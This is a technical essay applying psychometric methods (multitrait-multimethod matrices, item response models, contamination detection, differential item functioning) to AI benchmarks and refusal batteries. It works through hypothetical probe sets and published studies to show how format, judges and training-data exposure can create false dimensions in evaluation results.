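The analysis of real MMLU data covered all 57 subjects, using probabilities from about 6,480 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and binary results from 79 models on HELM. One factor fitted the probabilities much better than the binary results. Depending on the subject, the typical gap between the observed correlations and those implied by one factor was 0.07 to 0.20 for probabilities and 0.26 to 0.64 for binary results.

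Sample size could explain most of that difference. With 79 models, the tetrachoric correlation between two unrelated questions that 90% of models pass has a standard error of about 0.33. The first component's share of the variance was also not consistently higher for probabilities than for binary results. In virology it was 51% against 34%, but in conceptual physics it was 38% against 41%. A fairer test would convert the leaderboard models' own probabilities into passes and fails, so that both analyses used the same models.

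The probability results also show that apparent dimensionality can closely follow difficulty. The first component explained the least variance in high school mathematics, abstract algebra and college mathematics, at 21% to 28%, compared with 64% in high school psychology. The three mathematics subjects also had the highest median difficulties and the lowest average discriminations. In high school mathematics, 121 of the 270 questions had an estimated discrimination of zero.

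One possible explanation is a floor effect, in which many models were close to guessing. This may have happened because the leaderboard recorded how likely each answer option was without letting the model work through the problem. The remaining variation in scores could then be noise or a preference for certain answer letters, which would link questions that share a correct letter. The subjects might instead require several mathematical skills. Testing models that can work through the problems would help separate these explanations, unless the questions then became so easy that nearly every model passed.

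## Prompt format and scoring as sources of false dimensions

Even if the evaluators matched the 12 agent probes to the original refusal probes on difficulty, the agent probes would still share a tool format, a scaffold and a scorer. These could produce what psychometricians call a method factor, a dimension that comes from a shared procedure rather than the content of the probes.

No analysis of the invented battery can tell a method factor from a new trait. Suppose each added probe loads 0.6 on the old trait, c on a new trait and d on a reaction to the agent format, and that these three are uncorrelated. Two added probes then correlate at

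0.36 + c² + d²

An observed correlation of 0.52 means that c² + d² = 0.16. This could come entirely from the new trait (c = 0.4, d = 0), entirely from the format (c = 0, d = 0.4), or from any combination of the two. Testing more models would make the correlation estimate more precise but would not show how much each contributes, because every added probe has both the new content and the new format, and no original probe has either. HarmBench's contextual items have a similar problem, since they differ from its direct requests in length as well as content.

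### Crossing traits with formats

The standard remedy is to measure several traits by each of several methods, as Campbell and Fiske proposed in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. They recall that E. L. Thorndike suspected a "halo effect" in 1920, when ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. Thorndike could rely only on common sense to judge that this was too high, whereas measuring each trait by several methods provides a comparison. In data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but each rating correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait.

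For the refusal battery, the evaluators could cross two kinds of request with two formats:

| | Chat | Agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | The 40 original probes | 12 new probes in which the user tells the agent outright to do something harmful |
| Buried request | 12 new probes in which the user pastes an inbox into a message and asks for replies | The 12 added probes |

The next table gives the expected correlation between an added probe and a probe from each cell, assuming all probes load 0.6 on the old trait.

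| Added probe paired with | New trait | Format effect | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another added probe | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| A buried request in chat | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| A direct request to an agent | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| An original probe | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The existing battery supplies only the top and bottom rows, which are the same in every column, and the 24 new probes supply the middle two. With 60 independent models, this is enough data. If there is a new trait, removing the old one leaves the added probes with an average residual correlation of 0.25 (standard error about 0.05) with buried requests in chat and zero (standard error about 0.02) with direct requests to an agent.

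Campbell and Fiske set four criteria for such a matrix. First, measures of one trait by different methods should correlate substantially. Second, they should correlate more highly than measures that share neither trait nor method. Third, they should correlate more highly than measures of different traits by the same method. Fourth, the traits should show the same pattern of correlations whichever method is used. In the "half of each" column, buried requests meet the second criterion (0.44 against 0.36) but not the third (0.44 against 0.44). Campbell and Fiske thought failing the third was probably typical of research on individual differences.

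### The matching factor model

The corresponding factor model gives each score a loading on one trait factor and one method factor. The traits can correlate with one another, as can the methods. According to *Multitrait Multimethod Matrix* (Kenny, 2012), this model needs at least three traits and three methods. With two of each, the four scores have only six correlations, too few to estimate the model's ten unknowns (eight loadings, one correlation between the traits and one between the methods).

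Even a larger design fails if the loadings are equal. Let every score have a squared trait loading of a and a squared method loading of b, with a correlation of p between traits and q between methods. The model then predicts three values:

- same trait, different methods: a + bq
- different traits, same method: ap + b
- different traits, different methods: ap + bq

These are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 both when a = 0.4, p = 0.5, b = 0.3 and q = 1/3, and when a = 0.5, p = 0.6, b = 0.2 and q = 0. The method accounts for 30% of each score's variance in the first solution and 20% in the second, and no data can distinguish the two.

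Real loadings are never exactly equal, but they are often close enough to cause problems. In *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, Marsh and Bailey fitted this model to 255 matrices built from real data and 180 from simulated data. It gave a proper solution, without impossible values such as negative variances, for only 24% of the real matrices and 22% of the simulated ones. An alternative model replaces the method factors with correlated residuals for scores that share a method, and it gave proper solutions for 99% and 96%. But it assumes that different methods are unrelated (q = 0), so in the example above it would always return the 20% solution, even when the truth was 30%.

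Eid, in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions*, obtains an identified model by using one fewer method factor than there are methods. For the refusal battery, chat would be the natural reference method, and the remaining method factor would describe how models' agent results differ from what their chat results predict.

Another option is to replace separate trait and method factors with one latent factor for each combination of trait and method, estimated from several items. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, then apply Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to the correlations between these factors. The refusal battery would have four such factors. If there is a new trait, the two buried-request factors correlate at 1 and the two agent factors at 0.83. If there is a format effect, these values swap.

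### Where method factors come from in AI batteries

Response format can create a false dimension. On a multiple-choice probe, the scorer reads a letter or compares the probabilities of the options, while a free response needs a parser or a judge. A model that often gives the right answer in a form the parser cannot read will fail many free-response probes, regardless of what they test. Chat templates, the fixed markers that separate the user's text from the model's, can do the same. If evaluators use templates for the original probes but not for the added ones, models that depend heavily on their templates may do badly on all the added probes.

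Agent tasks introduce several method effects at once. In a task with many turns, an early mistake can ruin every later step, so models that lose track of long exchanges will fail for the same reason. A scaffold may also suit the way some models call tools better than others. Evaluators can test for a scaffold effect by running the same probes in a second scaffold. If probes correlate more highly within a scaffold than across scaffolds, part of their shared variance comes from the scaffold.

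The effect of language has been tested more thoroughly. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 models across 13 locales, using general and culture-specific questions in both English and a local language. They estimated a separate ability for each combination of question type and language with a Rasch model. On general questions, ability was never higher in the local language and averaged 0.79 lower. Results on cultural questions were mixed. Subtracting the gap between languages on general questions from the gap on cultural questions left an advantage for the local language in 98% of cases, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as better access to local knowledge.

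That subtraction removes the effect of language only if translation affects both kinds of question equally. The general questions were translated from English, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 translated the cultural questions into English. Losses in translation would lower local-language scores on the general questions and English scores on the cultural ones, both of which would enlarge the apparent advantage. Native speakers checked the cultural translations, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The researchers also scored open models by the probabilities of the answer options but took closed models' answers from generated text, so a difference between open and closed models could come from the scoring method.

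A language factor appears only if the language penalty differs in size between models, because a shift that all models share creates no dimension. The penalty did differ here, since models from China, the United Arab Emirates and France did comparatively well in their home languages. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), which proposes using Campbell and Fiske's matrix for language models, overlooks this distinction. It describes a hypothetical model that handles Bengali idioms when asked in English but fails when asked in Bengali, and treats the failure as proof of an artifact. One model's drop could equally mean that the Bengali questions are harder.

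Reverse-worded items can make a single trait look like two. Suppose some models tend to agree with any statement. After evaluators reverse the scores of negatively worded items, this tendency raises scores on the positive items and lowers them on the negative ones. If items load 0.6 on the trait and 0.4 on agreement, two items worded the same way correlate at 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and two worded in opposite ways at 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. A factor analysis will then separate the items by wording. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports results from giving models a human personality questionnaire. The internal consistency of the extraversion items (Cronbach's alpha, maximum 1) was 0.93 for the positively worded items alone and 0.17 with the reversed items included. Using only positive items would hide the problem, because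 agreement would look like part of the trait.

### One language model as the judge

Evaluators often use a language model to mark other models' responses. Any bias in this judge that is unrelated to the trait affects every score it gives. Suppose a judge gives longer answers higher scores, and each score loads 0.3 on length. This adds 0.09 to the correlation between any two probes it marks. If the judge marks only the 12 added probes and a fixed rule marks the original 40, each pair of added probes has a residual correlation of 0.09/0.64, or 0.14. With 60 independent models, the average of these correlations would be almost nine standard errors from zero.

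Contreras compared how three AI judges and a group of people rated the verbosity of models' responses. Across 25 models, the judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, and the human ratings at 0.44. But the judges' ratings of responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, barely correlated with length or formatting (at most 0.16). Evaluators therefore need to check a judge separately for each trait it rates.

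Using several judges averages out the biases they do not share, but any shared bias remains, and agreement between the judges cannot reveal it. Comparing their scores with human ratings of a subset of responses can reveal a shared bias, as can comparing them with a scorer that checks the outcome directly, such as whether the agent sent the harmful email.

### When every probe shares the method

Using one judge or one format for the whole battery produces a false general factor. If ten unrelated traits each have one score that loads 0.5 on a shared method factor, every pair of scores correlates at 0.25. The first principal component then has an eigenvalue of 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25 and accounts for about a third of the variance. The general alignment factor discussed later could be an artifact of this kind because it depends on a single judge.

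A large study of self-report questionnaires has the same ambiguity. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 language models 45 questionnaires written for people, on subjects from anxiety to authoritarianism. They presented one statement per request and asked for a number on that questionnaire's scale. They then reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and applied principal component analysis to the 50-by-45 table. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance and the second 12.0%. Thirty-two of the 45 questionnaires had an absolute correlation above 0.5 with the first component.

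They kept only the first factor or component from each questionnaire, which favours a general factor. The first factor or component usually follows the strongest pattern shared by a questionnaire's items. If a response habit affects all 45 questionnaires, this step will tend to keep the habit from each one and discard the rest.

The same questions were repeated under two other prompts, one telling the model to answer as a typical human would and the other asking it to answer as itself, using whatever in its own processing corresponded to the human experience. Compared with the neutral prompt, the human prompt reduced the typical variance between models by about 61%, while the prompt to answer as itself raised it by about 20%. Much of the disagreement between models under the neutral prompt therefore depended on whose perspective they answered from.

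The "answer as yourself" prompt also produced a large first component, with 41.3% of the variance, but that doesn't make it the same dimension as under the neutral prompt. A weighted score that correlated at 0.86 with the first component under the neutral prompt ranked the models differently under the two prompts, with a rank correlation of only 0.48. Random variation in the answers probably isn't the main reason, since averages over 35 repeated statements correlated at 0.92 under the neutral prompt.

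Plisiecki and colleagues think the component partly reflects how readily models claim inner experiences and how socially desirable their answers are. Three psychology students rated 289 of the statements on six properties, including these two, and the ratings explained 22.1% of the variation in how statements correlated with the component. The direction of the answer scales may have made this comparison less reliable. Seven of the ten statements with the strongest negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS questionnaire, whose published answer scale runs from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me". Unless the researchers reversed these answers, the negative correlations mean that models high on the component agreed with statements such as "How I dress is important to me".

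The same statements appear under all three prompts, so the study can separate the effect of the requested role from the effect of content. Because every answer is a number on a rating scale and the study does not measure behaviour, it cannot distinguish a disposition from a habitual way of filling in rating scales.

### Self-reports compared with behaviour

Contreras measured behaviour. The study began with 240 statements about habits specific to language models, such as adding context the user did not ask for. The 25 models, from 17 developers, rated each statement 30 times. Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors, but Contreras attributes most of them to small method effects and kept five in the final solution. These five were highly reliable (alpha of at least 0.93) and reappeared when Contreras split the repeated runs in half.

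The models also answered 20 ordinary user prompts five times each, for a total of 2,500 responses. The three AI judges rated every response for the same five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table gives the correlations across models between the three measures of each trait.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
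| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Self-reports thus mostly fail Campbell and Fiske's first criterion. With only 25 models, the individual correlations are very uncertain, but the average correlation is 0.09 and the upper end of its 95% interval is only 0.18. Unreliable human ratings cannot explain the result for guardedness, the trait closest to refusal, because people's ratings were most reliable for that trait. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reports, for example, placed it slightly below average in guardedness, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. A single format can therefore produce five stable, internally consistent factors that predict little outside it. Consistency among 12 agent probes is the same limited kind of evidence.

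The result for responsiveness suggests that AI judges and self-reports may share a bias. Self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, even though both groups rated responses from the same set. The difference (p = 0.042) would not be significant after correcting for tests of five traits, so it needs to be checked in a larger sample.

Contreras found a gap between what models report about themselves and how others rate their chat responses. The study cannot determine whether the gap comes from self-description or from the survey format, because all the self-reports are survey answers and all the behaviour is open-ended chat. The format clearly matters, since models' scores on 60 multiple-choice scenarios that Contreras wrote about the same habits had an average correlation of −0.07 with their scores on the statements. Comparing the scenario scores with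 the human ratings would help to show which format, if either, predicts behaviour. People and judges rated answers to the same 20 prompts, so their agreement is evidence that the ratings are sound but not that the traits extend to other situations.

### When the format is part of the trait

Campbell and Fiske point out that what counts as a trait and what counts as a method depends on what the tester wants to measure. Someone studying acquiescence wants to measure the tendency to agree, which is a nuisance in a personality test. For this reason, Marsh and colleagues treat both sides of the design as equally important. Their example measures five constructs, such as interest and achievement, in mathematics and four sciences, and it treats differences between these subjects as findings, just like differences between the constructs.

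Tool use may be a similar case. A model that reliably refuses to describe a harmful act might still carry it out as one step in a job. In the crossed design, this tendency would appear in the "format effect" column, because it would affect both direct and buried requests to an agent. Evaluators who dismissed that column as an artifact would discard the result that matters most to people deploying the model as an agent.

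To find the source of the extra dimension, the evaluators could run the agent probes in two scaffolds, each with its own scorer, while keeping the actions the same. If the dimension comes from the scaffold or scorer, agent probes from different scaffolds will correlate at 0.36, like any other pair of probes. If it comes from acting with tools, they will still correlate at 0.52.

Harmless agent tasks provide a second check. If models' positions on the extra dimension also predict how well they sort an ordinary inbox, the dimension at least partly reflects general skill with tools. This skill could raise or lower the refusal score, since a weak agent may miss the harmful email or be unable to act on it.

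## Training-data contamination as a false dimension

Contamination, where test items, their answers or close copies appear in a model's training data, can also create a false dimension. A model trained on an exam question may reproduce a memorized answer. A refusal probe has no answer to memorize, but training on the published request paired with a refusal can have much the same effect.

### Exposure as a second trait

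Exam boards face this problem when questions leak. Chen, Lu and Moustaki (2019), in *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data*, modelled a licensing exam in which some candidates may have seen some of the questions beforehand. In the Rasch version of their model, the log-odds of a pass are

log(P/(1 − P)) = θ − b + ξηδ

Here ξ is 1 for an exposed test-taker and 0 otherwise, η is 1 for a leaked question and 0 otherwise, and δ is the advantage. Because ξ and η are multiplied, the advantage applies only when an exposed test-taker answers a leaked question.

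The last term has the same form as a₂θ₂ in a two-dimensional item response model. Exposure is the second trait, with a loading of δ on leaked probes and zero on the rest. *Aberrant Response Patterns as a Multidimensional Phenomenon* (Clark, 2010) uses this idea to detect cheating by comparing factor models.

Suppose the invented refusal battery's 40 original probes are public and have a difficulty of 0, while its 12 agent probes are new and have a difficulty of 0.9. Models B and C have the same trait level, but B's developer trained it on the public probes, which gives it an advantage of 1.5 on them.

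| Model | Trait level | Exposed | Expected passes, original 40 | Expected passes, added 12 | Actual passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 | No | 33.8 | 8.3 | 34 and 11 |
| B | 0.2 | Yes | 33.8 | 4.0 | 34 and 4 |
| C | 0.2 | No | 22.0 | 4.0 | 22 and 4 |

In this example, the agent probes measure only θ, and the extra dimension is in the original probes. The agent probes can still seem to measure something new, because A and B tie on the original scale and separate on the agent probes.

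Evaluators may not be able to tell from the response matrix which set of probes is contaminated. If half the models are exposed, exposure is unrelated to ability, and θ has a standard deviation of 1, the original scale measures θ plus an exposure term with variance 1.5² × 0.25 = 0.56. Its correlation with θ is then 1/√1.56, or 0.80, about the same as the correlation between direct and contextual refusals in HarmBench. If each probe loads 0.6 on whatever its own set measures, defining the trait by either set leaves the probes in the other set with a residual correlation of 0.17. A partial leak is the exception, because if only 15 of the original probes leaked, those 15 will have residual correlations even when evaluators analyse the original scale alone.

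Exposure can also distort the link between old and new probes. In a simulation of exam equating, *Investigating the Impact of Compromised Anchor Items on IRT Equating* found that cheating raised the equated scores of everyone who took the compromised form, including those who had not cheated. In the example, exposure raises the average score on the original scale by 0.75. If evaluators use that scale to calibrate the agent probes, the probes will seem about 0.75 harder than they are. A model with no exposure then gets too much credit for passing them.

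### When exposure creates no dimension

If every model has seen the original probes and gains the same δ, the log-odds are θ − (b − δ), so the probes look easier by δ and the models keep their order. The correlation between the two sets is 0.91 when 90% of the models are exposed and 1 when all of them are.

Models can gain different amounts from the same exposure, though. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) deliberately trained four small models on the same kind of leaked maths problems. Relative to problems left out of training, accuracy on the leaked ones rose by 12.5 points in one model and 46 in another. Part of the 46-point rise arose because training made that model much worse at the left-out problems. Differences of this size could produce a dimension even if every model had seen every probe.

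Exposure can also correlate with ability, since newer models are more capable and published tests have had more time to enter their training data. In the example with half the models exposed, if exposure correlates at 0.5 with θ, the two sets correlate at 0.90 instead of 0.80. Much of the contamination is then hidden in the general factor.

Contamination is also hard to separate from difficulty. *BenchMarker (2026)* reports that contaminated multiple-choice questions had lower difficulty and discrimination in an item response model. Leaks could have lowered both, but *The Benchmark Ceiling (2026)* argues that easy items are also more likely to appear verbatim in training data. A dimension that separates easy old probes from hard new ones could therefore come from exposure, curvature or both.

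Kearns suggests that, by the law of large numbers, combining many benchmarks should reduce the effect of problems such as contamination. That works if the errors are unrelated across benchmarks. But a developer that uses unfiltered web data may train on many public benchmarks at once, and averaging won't remove an error that those benchmarks share.

### Public tests and fresh copies

The most direct check for contamination is to write new versions of the public probes. In 2024 researchers did this for GSM8K by creating GSM1k, a set of new problems similar in style and difficulty. Opoku and Banahene recount that accuracy fell by up to 8% for some model families and hardly at all for others. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider contamination a likely cause of such drops. The difference in drops between model families could create a false dimension.

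Opoku and Banahene ran their own comparison on 200 GSM8K problems and 200 ARC questions, with two fresh versions of each that changed the wording but kept the facts and answer. Five open models scored between 2.5 points lower and 4.5 points higher on the public versions than on the fresh ones, and every 95% interval for the difference included zero.

The planted leaks show that this result rules out little. Across the four models, training on public GSM8K problems raised accuracy by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing an original with its paraphrase would reveal only the 6-point difference. Opoku and Banahene estimate that such a comparison misses 76% of the effect, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. One model gained 18 points on the leaked problems but did slightly better still on the paraphrases, so the difference would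 have had the wrong sign.

On ARC, the rewrites changed the question but kept the answer options word for word. After questions leaked with their correct answers, one model gained 49 points on the originals and 51 on the rewrites. It gained 24 points on rewrites that also reworded the options. A paraphrase can therefore keep most of a leaked probe's loading on the exposure dimension. If evaluators add paraphrases to a battery, these will group with the old probes, and the exposure dimension will look like a stable trait. Evaluators need new problems to distinguish the two.

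Frontier developers have made smaller comparisons. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic describes changing 100 questions from CharXiv, a test of chart reading, so that the correct answers were different. Most of the original question-and-answer pairs were in the training data, yet Mythos Preview and two competitors' models scored higher on the changed questions. Anthropic concludes that memorisation contributed little. The result is evidence against a large effect, but the changed questions may have been easier, which would hide a small one.

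### Publication dates and training cutoffs

A model can't have trained on a probe that did not exist before its training cutoff. Evaluators can therefore compare models and probes on either side of a cutoff. Suppose problem set 1 appeared in mid-2025 and set 2 in mid-2026. An older model's training data end before either set appeared, while a newer model's end between the two dates.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Fall in log-odds |
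|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 40% | 0.41 |
| Newer model | 80% | 60% | 0.98 |

The older model's drop measures how much harder set 2 is. The newer model's extra drop of 0.58 estimates its advantage from exposure. Its greater ability cancels out. With 100 problems in each set, the standard error is roughly 0.4, so evaluators need many models or many more problems.

This comparison requires old models' results on new probes, which are often missing, as they are for LiveCodeBench. A test's publication date can also be misleading if the test reuses older material. CharXiv takes its charts from published papers, and SWE-bench takes its tasks from resolved issues in public code repositories, so the relevant date is that of the source material.

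A new test doesn't stay new for long. In early 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a less contaminated replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It later reported that pass rates on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. We can't tell from the pass rates alone how much of that rise came from better programming and how much from greater exposure to the tasks.

### Correlating the dimension with memorisation

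If a second dimension reflects exposure to the probes during training, models that score high on it should also have memorised more of them. *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners (2025)* classified between 909 and 982 of 14,006 MMLU questions as memorised for each of three models. Evaluators could compute such a count for every model they test and correlate it with scores on the second dimension. They would have to control for general ability, since more capable models may also memorise more.

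OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a more active search for contamination, in which GPT-5 questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI also reviewed 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and judged that 59.4% had serious flaws, such as tests that required details missing from the description. A model that has memorized the fix has a clear advantage on the flawed tasks, so an exposure dimension should load most heavily on them.

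OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to its problems during training. Anthropic reached a more reassuring conclusion about Mythos Preview. When Anthropic removed problems that its detectors flagged as possibly memorised, the model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The two results are compatible because exposure shared by both models would raise both scores without changing the lead.

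Memorisation measures can err in both directions. Opoku and Banahene found that one model was more confident on the public wording of ARC questions but no more accurate, although the difference in confidence was not significant after correcting for ten tests. A model may therefore recognise a question without being better at answering it. String matching also misses reworded copies. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that posed the same task as a test problem in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the copies they found for either of two coding benchmarks.

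Memorised text is sometimes what the evaluators want to measure, as with the copyright items that Stewart and colleagues analysed in HarmBench.

### Unequal difficulty and targeted training

Scores on public and fresh probes can differ even when no questions have leaked. Opoku and Banahene cite a reanalysis in which clean models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases of HellaSwag items than on the originals. To estimate such gaps, they also wrote and paraphrased 100 private questions. Because these questions were private, any difference in scores between the originals and their paraphrases must come from the rewriting. But the private set was small, and their full decision rule would have detected a real 10-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits. Sometimes a fair comparison isn't possible. Anthropic left MMMU-Pro, a test with images, out of its system card because it couldn't make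 enough variants of equal difficulty.

Targeted training is a harder objection. Developers can train a model on a benchmark's style without showing it the items, and Bean and colleagues point out that methods can overfit a popular benchmark even when everyone acts in good faith. Spiesberger and colleagues tested how far such gains spread by training Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in MuSR. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the copies were exact or reworded. Training on similar texts that were not copies had almost no effect. Accuracy on unseen MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points with only four copies per 10,000 training items, roughly the rate they estimated for real training data.

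Accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles did not improve, which suggests the models learned something specific to MuSR. However, accuracy on the puzzles was close to chance, so they are a weak test of transfer.

Fresh probes in the original style would inherit this kind of gain, so they would agree with the old probes and hide the problem. Evaluators need a different test of the same skill as well. In idealised form, the possible causes of a high score on the old probes predict these results:

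| Cause | Paraphrases of old probes | New probes, same style | Different test, same skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised wording | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Memorised answers | Gain | No gain | No gain |
| Practice on the style | Gain | Gain | No gain |
| Greater skill | Gain | Gain | Gain |

Real training mixes these causes. *Benchmark Contamination (2026)* distinguishes at least five types of contamination and argues that a private test set addresses only one. Chen and colleagues warn that their model of cheating on educational tests attributes every departure from the baseline to leaked questions, even if the real cause is a second ability. They suggest checking the baseline on data with no leaks, which for AI batteries means data from models whose training ended before the probes existed.

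Private probes still help. According to *An Item Response Model for Characterizing Test Compromise* (Segall, 2002), the effect of leaks can be estimated when some items are known to be secure. The 12 agent probes can serve as the secure items if they are unpublished and measure the same trait as the original scale, but the evaluators are still trying to find out whether they measure the same trait.

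### Training on published safety prompts

Sets of harmful requests such as AdvBench and HarmBench are public, and developers have a good reason to train on them, because a model that learns to refuse a dangerous request is safer in at least that respect. If the refusals extend to requests outside those sets, training raises θ and creates no false dimension. If they don't, the published probes overstate the model's safety, as they do for model B.

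Researchers have studied leaked exam questions far more than leaked safety prompts, so the size of this effect is uncertain. In a possible example from its system card, Anthropic added 12 harder cases to its test of malicious coding requests, and earlier models scored lower because they often failed to refuse the new ransomware tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 83% of malicious requests on the updated test, and Mythos Preview refused 97%. Earlier models may have been trained on requests closer to the old cases, but the new cases may simply be harder, or the newer model may be better at refusing.

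For the invented battery, the evaluators could write 12 new chat requests that cover the same harms at the same difficulty, and keep them private. If B learned only the published prompts, it should refuse about 55% of the new ones, as C does. If the agent probes measure a second trait, B should refuse about 85%, as it does on the original scale. Twelve probes are too few to distinguish these explanations for one model, but averaging the results over 30 exposed models would be enough.

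B might also refuse 85% of the new requests because its training covered chat requests in general. It would still fail the agent probes, and its results would look the same as those of a model with a low level on a second trait. In that case, the second dimension is a real difference in behaviour caused by uneven safety training.

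## Differential item functioning across model generations and developers

Uneven safety training and exposure to published prompts often affect whole groups of models, such as one developer's models or one generation. Psychometricians look for such group effects by testing for differential item functioning (DIF). A probe shows DIF if models from two groups have the same trait level but different chances of passing it.

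Groups of models can differ in average trait level without DIF. On HarmBench, closed models averaged 0.776 and open models 0.507. But when Stewart and colleagues compared closed and open models with similar estimated levels of refusal, no item showed a significant difference.

Faster progress on some tasks than on others isn't necessarily DIF either. In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed METR's time-horizon tasks, grouped by how long they take people. On tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, AI models' success rate rose by 6 percentage points per year before September 2024 and by 37 per year afterwards. A Rasch model with a single rising ability predicts 39 for the later period, because the AI models had reached the steep part of the curve for those tasks. Newer models clearly beat the prediction only on tasks of more than four hours, where the success rate rose by 21 points per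 year and the Rasch model predicted 13.

### Matching models on the trait

The Mantel-Haenszel test sorts models into bands by trait level and compares the groups within each band. Suppose the 60 models in the invented refusal battery consist of 30 older and 30 newer ones, with these results on one agent probe:

| Passes on the original 40 probes | Older models that pass | Newer models that pass |
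|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 4 |
| 20 to 30 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Over 30 | 6 of 8 | 14 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

Without matching, the newer models' odds of passing are 3.6 times the older models' odds, and the difference is significant (p = 0.02). But newer models also do better on the original scale. In the top band, 20 of all 24 models pass, so if generation made no difference we would expect 13.3 of the 16 newer models to pass. Over the three bands the expected number is 20.1, and the actual number is 22. Ackerman and Ma give the test statistic as

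MH = (|A − E| − ½)² / V

where A is the actual number, E the expected number and V its variance. Here V is 2.52 and MH is 0.80, far below the 5% threshold of 3.84. The matched odds ratio is 2.2, and with so few models the test could easily miss a real difference of that size.

Logistic regression uses the trait level itself instead of bands:

log(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

G is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. If β₃ is zero and β₂ is not, one generation has the same advantage at every trait level, which psychometricians call uniform DIF. If β₃ is not zero, the advantage changes with the trait level and may reverse. The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss a reversal because opposite differences at low and high trait levels can cancel out.

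Testing the 12 agent probes together gives more power. Shealy and Stout introduced SIBTEST, a method for doing this, in *A Model-Based Standardization Approach that Separates True Bias/DIF from Group Ability Differences* (1993). The analyst chooses a set of trusted items and a set of suspect ones. SIBTEST takes the difference between the groups' average scores on the suspect items at each score on the trusted items, then averages these differences across those scores. An extended battery is already divided this way, with the 40 original probes as the trusted set and the 12 agent probes as the suspect set. SIBTEST tests for a gap between groups, while DIMTEST tests for covariance among the added probes.

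Matching on an observed score is slightly biased when the groups' averages differ. Suppose newer models average two standard deviations higher on the trait, and the original scale has an information of 20. A newer model will then be about 0.1 higher on the true trait than an older model with the same score, because the newer model's score is more likely to be too low by chance and the older model's too high. This error favours newer models on every probe. SIBTEST corrects for it with a regression adjustment.

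### Anchors

Every DIF test needs anchors, which are items that work the same way in both groups and so put the groups on a common scale. The response matrix alone cannot identify them. If all 52 probes became easier for newer models by the same amount, the results would look exactly like a rise in the newer models' trait level.

If the 12 added probes alone are 1 logit (a unit of log-odds) easier for newer models, an analyst who uses all 52 probes as anchors will attribute part of this advantage to the newer models' trait level. The added probes will seem about 0.77 logits easier for newer models, and the original probes about 0.23 logits harder. With 40 added probes, the added set would seem 0.5 logits easier and the original set 0.5 logits harder, and the analyst could not tell from the matrix which set had changed. Leaked original probes that favoured older models would produce the same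 pattern.

Analysts often purify the anchors by removing flagged items from the matching score and repeating the test. This works when most items are free of DIF, but not when half the battery shifts together. Using the original probes as anchors avoids the problem only if those probes work the same way in both generations.

### Measurement invariance

DIF concerns single items. The corresponding property of a whole test is measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, use William Meredith's definition from 1993, which requires the distribution of results at each trait level to be the same in every group. In a factor model, X = α + λξ + ε, where ξ is the trait, analysts usually check this in steps:

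| Level of invariance | What must be equal between groups | Comparison it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which probes load on which dimension | The general structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings, λ | How traits vary and correlate |
| Scalar, or strong | Also the intercepts, α | Average trait levels |
| Strict | Also the variance of the noise, ε | Spread of observed scores |

A shift in difficulty breaks scalar invariance, and a change in discrimination breaks metric invariance.

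In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), an early study of language models, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues found a failure at the first level. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer a human personality questionnaire while imitating various personas, and the items did not form the five clear groups that they form in human data.

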